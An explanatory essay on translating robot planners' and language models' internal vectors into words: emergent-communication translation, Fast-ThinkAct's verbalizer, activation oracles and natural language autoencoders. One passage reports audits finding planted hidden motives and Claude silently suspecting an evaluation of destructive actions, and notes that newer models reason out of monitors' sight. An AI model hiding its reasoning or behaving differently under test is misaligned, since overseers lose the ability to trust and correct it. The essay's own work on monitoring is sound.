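Andreas and colleagues tested translation on the driving game and two simpler games, in which the sender had to indicate one of two colours or one of two photographs of birds. They measured understanding with a modelled human, a simple program fitted to people's messages. The program received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to pick the one the sender was in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program agreed with real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other games.

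| Game | Vector, to another learned agent | Vector, translated by frequency | Vector, translated by belief | Human message, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 100% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 95% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 85% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

Belief-preserving translation did better than the frequency method every time. On colours, it did slightly better than messages from people, which suggests that the agent had found a better way to distinguish colours and that the translation preserved it. The translations of bird messages, such as "large bird" and "black wings", suggest that the agents relied on size and colour.

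The translations did poorly in the driving task, which is more relevant to robots. Another learned agent scored 35 points above chance, but the modelled human with a translation scored only 7 points above chance, so the translation lost four fifths of the advantage. Human messages gave a 27-point advantage, so short phrases can convey much more about a driver's situation than these translations did.

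The researchers also paired a learned car with recordings of human drivers, translating the humans' messages into vectors. The average reward was 1.54 with belief-preserving translation, 1.49 with the frequency method and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two learned cars. The pairs completed 67% of games with either the belief-preserving or the frequency method and 64% with random translations, so completing a game is little evidence of a good translation. This test measures translation from English to vectors, which would help an owner correct the kitchen robot's command but not read it.

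### Keeping the vector and changing the scene

In a follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) judged a vector's meaning by the receiver's choices in many scenes. A sender network encoded a chosen subset of up to 20 objects as a vector, and a receiver network had to identify the objects in that subset. The researchers then kept the vector, replaced the objects and recorded which new ones the receiver selected. They compared these choices with those implied by a person's description of the original subset, such as "all the green objects that are not triangles".

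The human description predicted 92% of the choices about single objects and every choice in 63% of scenes. It predicted every choice in all the scenes for only 35% of vectors. A rule that selected only exact copies of the original objects scored 74%, 27% and 5% on the same three measures. People's descriptions were a good guide to the vectors, but most vectors differed from them in at least one scene. For the kitchen robot, a vector might match "pick up the mug" in eleven scenes but send the arm to a child's cup in the twelfth.

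The two standards of translation also agree more often when tested across many scenes. "Few" and "hexagon" lead to the same action if the receiver only pulls a lever for size, but to different actions if it must also point to the shape. Similarly, an auditor can replay a robot's command in varied scenes to rule out sentences that fit the original movement by coincidence.

Andreas and Klein also found that a single linear transformation roughly turned a vector into its negation. The result was right for 97% of objects, and 45% of the time it was right for every object in every scene. If a robot's vectors had a similar structure, a translator could build phrases such as "anything except the glass" from parts instead of choosing from a fixed list.

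### When no sentence fits

A translator always returns something, as do the searches for a matching state described earlier, so an overseer should see the distance as well as the sentence. A large distance should count as "no translation found".

Sometimes a translation is inexact because the list of available phrases contains no exact one. The driving maps have 64 squares, and a vector could identify one of them exactly. If "going north" leaves eight squares equally likely, its distance from that vector is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. "Row 3, column 5" would be exact, but the translator could choose only phrases that players had sent more than three times. Allowing longer sentences would make exact translations of positions possible, but a large vector can hold far more information than any short sentence.

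In other cases, people may have no word for the distinction that the planner makes. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for such concepts. They showed that one new word could control the length of a language model's answers and another could make its answers more varied. These examples show people controlling a model, which is easier to demonstrate than people learning a concept from one. New words would help only with vectors that recur. For example, if the kitchen planner often used a vector for "graspable, but only after turning it", engineers could name it and teach the name with examples.

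Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition for guaranteeing that a concept translates between two agents. The agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links the two sets. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's only if either set of observations alone is enough to determine the first agent's variable. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from any large region, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about another.

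Such variables don't always exist, and we have no particular reason to expect a planner's command to be one. If the command depends on how slippery a handle is, and only one sensor detects this, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the overseer's concepts cover it. Translation may still be possible, but someone would have to test whether it is.

The training task may also affect how easily a planner's vectors can be translated. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated languages that agents had developed in reference games, without any paired examples. The languages were easier to translate when the agents had to describe more varied things, and more difficult to interpret when the tasks were harder and had little variety. A planner trained in many homes might therefore be easier to translate than one trained on a single assembly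 line, though the study did not include robots.

### Rebuilding the vector from the words

Recent work on language models instead judges a description by whether a second network can rebuild the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use this standard to train a verbalizer, a model that turns vectors into text, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The standard requires no human players or list of phrases, so it is much easier to apply to a large model.

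However, Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a vector without being true of it. For example, one of the kitchen robot's vectors might be described as "the command sent just before the gripper closes on the mug, because the planner thinks it is rubbish". The first half alone might be enough to reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the claim about rubbish could be false without lowering the score.

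In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the second network to judge descriptions of vectors. A vector's own description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference from the 50% expected by chance could be due to chance. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which a verbalizer started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, yet the second network recovered 68% of the variation in the vectors from its descriptions, compared with 70% for normal training.

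The belief distance would penalise many of these errors, because it compares each sentence with recorded situations. If the vector occurs only when a mug is on the counter, a sentence about a knife will score badly. But the record covers what the planner observed, and an auditor may also want to know what it inferred or intended. A recording can show whether there was a mug on the counter, but not whether the planner had mistaken it for rubbish. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer from their own observations.

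## Models trained to put latent plans into words

Andreas and colleagues tried to translate vectors that agents had developed during training, which nobody had designed for people to read. A designer who controls the planner's training can make translation easier by rewarding the planner for vectors that a language model can turn into sensible text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot planner this way, mainly to make it faster. Robot models that reason in words generate about 250 tokens before the robot moves, which can take several seconds. Fast-ThinkAct generates six vectors instead, and a small language model, the verbalizer, can turn them into a paragraph.

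### From 250 tokens to six vectors

The training uses two copies of a VLM with three billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, reasons in text, and the other, the student, learns to reason in vectors. For the kitchen robot, one round of training would go like this:

1. The teacher receives a camera image and the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher". It writes five different chains of reasoning, each followed by a path for the gripper.
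2. A reward function scores each attempt, partly by how well its path matches a correct one. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to reason as it did in the better attempts.
3. The training program keeps the reasoning from the best attempt, $\tau^+$, and from the worst, $\tau^-$.
4. The student receives the same image and instruction and generates six latent vectors, $z$, one after another.
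5. The verbalizer, which has 0.6 billion parameters, receives $z$ and computes how likely it would be to write each of the two chains.
6. Five extra inputs, called spatial tokens, follow the latents. The student processes them in parallel, and a small network turns each result into a waypoint, a point on the image that the gripper should pass through. The teacher needs 60 to 70 text tokens to write the same five points.

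The student's loss has three parts. One is the squared distance between its waypoints and the correct ones. Another pulls its internal state at the answer towards the teacher's state after $\tau^+$. The third is the verbalizer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^+ \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p_\psi(\tau^- \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right)\right].$$

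Here $p_\psi(\tau \mid z)$ is the probability that the verbalizer writes the text $\tau$ when it receives the latents, and $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ is the probability without them. Each fraction measures how much the latents raise the probability of that text. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta = 0.1$ weights the difference.

If the latents raise the log-probability of the good reasoning by 8 and of the bad reasoning by 3, the difference is 5 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$. If they raised both by 8, the loss would be 0.69, the same as if they had no effect. The loss depends only on how much more the latents favour the good reasoning than the bad.

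For the first 3,000 training steps, the verbalizer learns with an ordinary next-token loss to write $\tau^+$ from the latents. The researchers then freeze it and switch to the preference loss for another 1,500 steps, so only the student can still adapt. Finally, they freeze the student too and train a controller on robot demonstrations.

### Readability did not cost performance

All the robot tests took place in simulation. On two standard sets of tasks with one arm, the success rates and the time per decision were:

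| System | Parameters | LIBERO | SimplerEnv-Google | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct | 7 billion | 84.4% | 68.3% | 7.5 s |
| MolmoAct | 7 billion | 86.8% | 64.9% | 6.7 s |
| ThinkAct | 3 billion | 83.1% | 64.7% | 5.7 s |
| Fast-ThinkAct | 3 billion | 89.7% | 68.7% | 0.8 s |

Huang and colleagues report that Fast-ThinkAct cuts latency by up to 89.3% compared with the larger ThinkAct, and by 86% compared with the ThinkAct of the same size. On harder two-arm tasks, Fast-ThinkAct succeeded 65.7% of the time, ThinkAct 62.4%, and the controller without a reasoning planner 56.4%. When the researchers randomised the scenes, these rates fell to 26.4%, 24.7% and 22.8%.

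They also removed parts of the loss. The reasoning score below averages three tests of answering questions about everyday and robot scenes, and the robot score averages success on the three sets of simulated tasks:

| Training | Reasoning | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 52.8 | 68.2 |
| No verbalizer loss | 48.5 | 66.9 |
| Neither verbalizer loss nor matching of the teacher's state | 47.7 | 64.9 |
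| The teacher, reasoning in text | 49.8 | 67.2 |

Training the latents to be readable therefore improved performance, although readability itself may not be the cause. The verbalizer loss also teaches the student to prefer good reasoning to bad, so removing it takes away that training signal as well as the readability constraint. The largest drop, from 60.8 to 53.8, was on RoboVQA, which scores how closely the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference. The effect was smaller on the robot arm, where removing the verbalizer loss lowered performance by 1.3 points. Removing the match with the teacher's state as well lowered it by another 2.

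Limiting the teacher to six text tokens lowered its average reasoning score from 49.8 to 46.3, so shortening the text was not a good alternative.

### The words and the movement come from different vectors

An owner who reads "the arm moves to the mug and grips it" wants to know whether the arm is about to do that. In Fast-ThinkAct, the words, the waypoints and the movement come from different places:

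| Output | Computed from |
|---|---|
| Text | The six latents |
| Waypoints | The spatial tokens' features at the end of the student |
| Movement | The spatial tokens' stored features from earlier layers, the latest observation and the instruction |

The stored features are called the key-value cache. As a transformer processes a token, each layer saves two lists of numbers that the model can use to look up information when it processes later tokens. The controller reads the lists for the five spatial tokens.

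The latents can still affect the arm, because the spatial tokens come after them and can use them. But the spatial tokens can also use the image and the instruction directly. If those are enough to find the right path, the latents could hold a correct plan that has almost no influence on the movement. The ablations don't settle this, because they compare students retrained with different losses instead of testing changes to the latents of a trained student.

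The waypoints are probably better evidence for an overseer. They come from the same tokens that guide the controller, and anyone can compare them with the path that the gripper takes. They could be better still if the controller used the features from which the waypoints are computed. When the researchers tried this, success on LIBERO was 87.1% instead of 89.7%. A designer could accept that loss to have the drawn path and the movement depend on the same features.

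The verbalizer's training gives further reasons for caution, because it learned to write only the reasoning that came before the best of five answers. The reward scored the answers, so reasoning with a false step could count as good if it happened to reach a good answer. The verbalizer also had little practice at describing a plan that was going wrong, which is when an auditor would need it. If the planner confused the wine glass with the mug, the verbalizer might still write a sound plan for the mug.

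A pretrained language model can also produce fluent text from very little information. In one example, the teacher reasoned at length about whether a room was on the ground floor and got it wrong, while the text from the student's latents correctly pointed to the view from the window. That text also contains "Wait" and "Hmm", because the verbalizer had learned to imitate a teacher that writes this way. The student had generated six vectors in a row, and there is no reason to think it hesitated.

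Freezing the verbalizer may also let the student lower its loss by finding latents that make this particular network favour the good text, whether or not they encode the reasoning in it. Training a second verbalizer from scratch on the finished latents would help to check for this. If the two verbalizers produced very different text from the same latents, at least one verbalizer would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer hallucinates, "occasionally producing plausible but inaccurate descriptions", but they don't say how often. They add that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer is optional when the robot runs. The robot can therefore succeed at every task while the text is wrong. To have any record of the robot's plans, the owner would need to run the verbalizer during the task or store the latents to verbalize later.

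### Changing the latents and comparing both outputs

A direct test would change the latents and check whether the words and the movement change together. Cercola and colleagues tested only the movement, comparing the steerable plan described earlier with written commands to the same controller. Requesting one cube instead of the other changed how often the arm lifted it by 54 percentage points through the plan vector and by 2 through text. When the vector and the text specified different cubes, the arm followed the vector in all 240 attempts, so an overseer who read only the text would have been wrong about the arm's target every time.

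For Fast-ThinkAct, the full test could work like this:

1. Put a mug and a glass on the counter. Record the latents $z_{\text{mug}}$ when the instruction names the mug, and $z_{\text{glass}}$ when it names the glass.
2. Give the robot an instruction that leaves the choice open, such as "put something in the dishwasher". Otherwise the instruction could settle the choice regardless of the latents.
3. Replace the student's latents with a mixture, $z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{mug}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{glass}}$, and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.
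4. For each mixture, recompute the spatial tokens, run the controller with the same random noise, and record which object the arm approaches.
5. Give the same mixture to the verbalizer and record which object the text names.
6. Repeat with the objects in each other's places, and with random changes to the latents of the same size.

| | The arm switches to the glass | The arm stays with the mug |
|---|---|---|
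| **The text switches to the glass** | The text follows something that steers the arm | The text describes content that the controller doesn't use |
| **The text stays with the mug** | The verbalizer misses part of the command | The change was too small, or something else settles the choice |

The lower left result is the most dangerous, because the owner would read a reassuring text while the arm reached for the glass. It also matters where each output switches, because if the text switches at $\alpha = 0.3$ and the arm at $\alpha = 0.8$, they don't match for half of the range. Mixed latents may be unlike those both networks were trained on, so a mismatch in the middle of the range is less worrying than one with unmixed latents from a real run.

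The design alone implies that changing the cached features of the spatial tokens while leaving the latents alone may change how the arm moves but will not change the text, because the verbalizer never receives those features. A verbalizer meant to describe the command should therefore receive what the controller receives.

If the words and the arm agreed in all of 60 independent trials, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 trials, all in agreement. Agreement about the target wouldn't support other claims in the text. If the verbalizer wrote "the mug is dirty, so it goes in the dishwasher", testing the reason would require latents from scenes where the mug is clean and scenes where it is dirty.

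### General tools for language models

Researchers have built broader versions of the verbalizer for language models, whose internal vectors are called activations. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains one language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another's activations. Their training data came from conversations in which an assistant had been told to behave a certain way, for example like a pirate. The decoder received the activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

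Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mixture. They added seven sets of yes-or-no questions and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The resulting model, an activation oracle, receives a question with placeholders in it. At each placeholder, the program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

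$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources, but it discards their length. The oracle receives $(0.6, 0.8)$ for both $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$. If the length of a robot's command vector encoded how hard to grip, an oracle with this design couldn't recover that information.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without being asked questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward a verbalizer for descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. According to Šekrst and Geld, training was unstable when both networks started as exact copies of the target model, so the developers first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore start out as guesses about that text, and the later reward doesn't explicitly require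 them to be true.

These tools have mostly been tested on models with planted secrets, because the researchers then know the right answer:

| Tool | Task | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Name the secret word that a model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
| Activation oracle | Find a hidden instruction that a model follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool |
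| Natural language autoencoder | Help an auditor find a model's hidden motivation without its training data | 12% to 15% | Under 3% with other tools |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The improvement was modest for the hidden instruction and large for the secret word and the hidden motivation, but the tools still failed in most attempts at those two tasks. An auditor with one of these tools might find a planted motive that would otherwise stay hidden, but couldn't treat an empty result as evidence that there was no such motive.

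Anthropic uses the autoencoders to audit models before releasing them. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. This difference makes it less likely that the verbalizer writes about tests at random, but it doesn't confirm any single description.

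Anthropic's interest in such tools has grown as written reasoning has become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations. Lindsey expects this monitoring problem to worsen in language models. It already exists in robots whose planners send only vectors, because there is no written plan to read.

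### When the descriptions go wrong

Anthropic warns that the autoencoders invent details. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors in an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. For the last 50 steps of training, another language model rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalised claims it contradicted, which improved accuracy substantially. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. For a robot, a description like "the arm may interact with an object" would rarely be false, but it wouldn't help an owner worried about the wine glass.

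They also ran the part of the joint test that concerns words, adding vectors for 58 concepts to the model's activations and checking whether the descriptions mentioned those concepts. The descriptions did so more often as training went on, but less often after the phase that rewarded accuracy. A verbalizer can therefore make fewer false claims while becoming less sensitive to changes in the vector, so a designer should measure both.

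Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps, but descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems later became less informative, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the details an auditor wants contribute little to an accurate rebuild, so other content replaces them. In the extreme case, a description could repeat the text that produced the activation.

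This also makes the tools easy to overrate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. A verbalizer for the kitchen robot could similarly recover the instruction "put the mug in the dishwasher" and report that the target is the mug, even if the planner had chosen the glass. A fair test would compare the verbalizer with a model that receives only the instruction and the camera image, and would focus on runs where the planner made a mistake.

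Questions about what caused a model's behaviour seem to be the hardest. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's description to decide whether the square had caused the error. The researchers then removed the square and checked whether the model's answer changed, to see if the judge was right. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor any of their improvements raised the score on this test. They cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders were no better than a transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

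An overseer will often ask this kind of question about a robot, such as whether the arm slowed down because of the child. The results suggest that the overseer should test this by removing the child from a simulated scene and rerunning the command, and should use a verbalizer mainly for ideas about what to remove.

### What would have to hold for a robot

LatentQA, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all learned from the activations of language models. Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer learned from a robot planner's latents, but those latents had been trained to be readable. The three general tools would need further work before they could be applied to an ordinary subgoal vector.

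The autoencoder would need to have been trained on vectors like the one it describes. This is easiest when the planner's VLM stays frozen, as in GR00T N1.5, because an autoencoder trained on that VLM would still fit the features it passes on. An autoencoder may also still work after the VLM is lightly fine-tuned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned language models, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest. Training on errors in the robot's actions changed Helix's whole planner, so engineers would probably have to train a new autoencoder for it.

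Collecting enough vectors wouldn't be difficult. The basic autoencoder for Qwen3-8B trained for 500 steps on batches of 256, so it used at most 128,000 activations. The original Helix produces that many vectors in four to five hours, but neighbouring vectors are similar, so more hours would be better. Getting the first descriptions would be harder, because no text leads up to a robot's command. Another model could caption the next second of video, for example "the gripper closes on the mug". The verbalizer would then begin by describing what usually happens next, which may not be what the vector makes the controller do.

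The rebuilt vector would also have to work in the robot. An average squared error treats every direction in the vector alike, while a controller may depend heavily on a few. The sparse autoencoders that Grant and colleagues tested, for example, captured nearly all the variation but made the robot fail almost every time. An engineer should therefore send the controller the rebuilt vector $\hat v$ in place of the original $v$ and measure

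$$\lVert \pi(o, v; \epsilon) - \pi(o, \hat v; \epsilon) \rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the observation and $\epsilon$ the controller's random noise. If the arm still fetches the mug, the description contains what the controller needed for that movement. If it doesn't, the description has left out something important, however sensible it sounds. Even a successful rebuild could rely on an odd choice of words that the second network has learned to interpret, so the engineer should reword the description and try again.

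This arrangement would also let people write commands. The owner could change "pick up the glass" to "pick up the mug", and the second network would turn the new sentence into a vector for the controller. Fast-ThinkAct has no such network, so people can read its text but can't edit it to change what the controller does.

An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which would limit how often an overseer could use the tool. At 300 tokens per vector, describing every command in a four-minute dishwasher run at the original Helix's rate would take 500,000 to 650,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighbouring activations before describing them. This helped when the information was present throughout a passage but hurt when it was concentrated at one point. For the kitchen robot, averaging a second of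 commands might preserve "carrying the mug" but lose a brief switch to the glass.

Robots have one advantage over language models, which is that their movements can be checked against the text. If the text names the glass as the target, a camera can usually show within seconds whether the arm goes to it. Engineers could therefore check thousands of such claims automatically and use the results in the last phase of training. The recordings would not show whether the planner had mistaken the glass for a mug.
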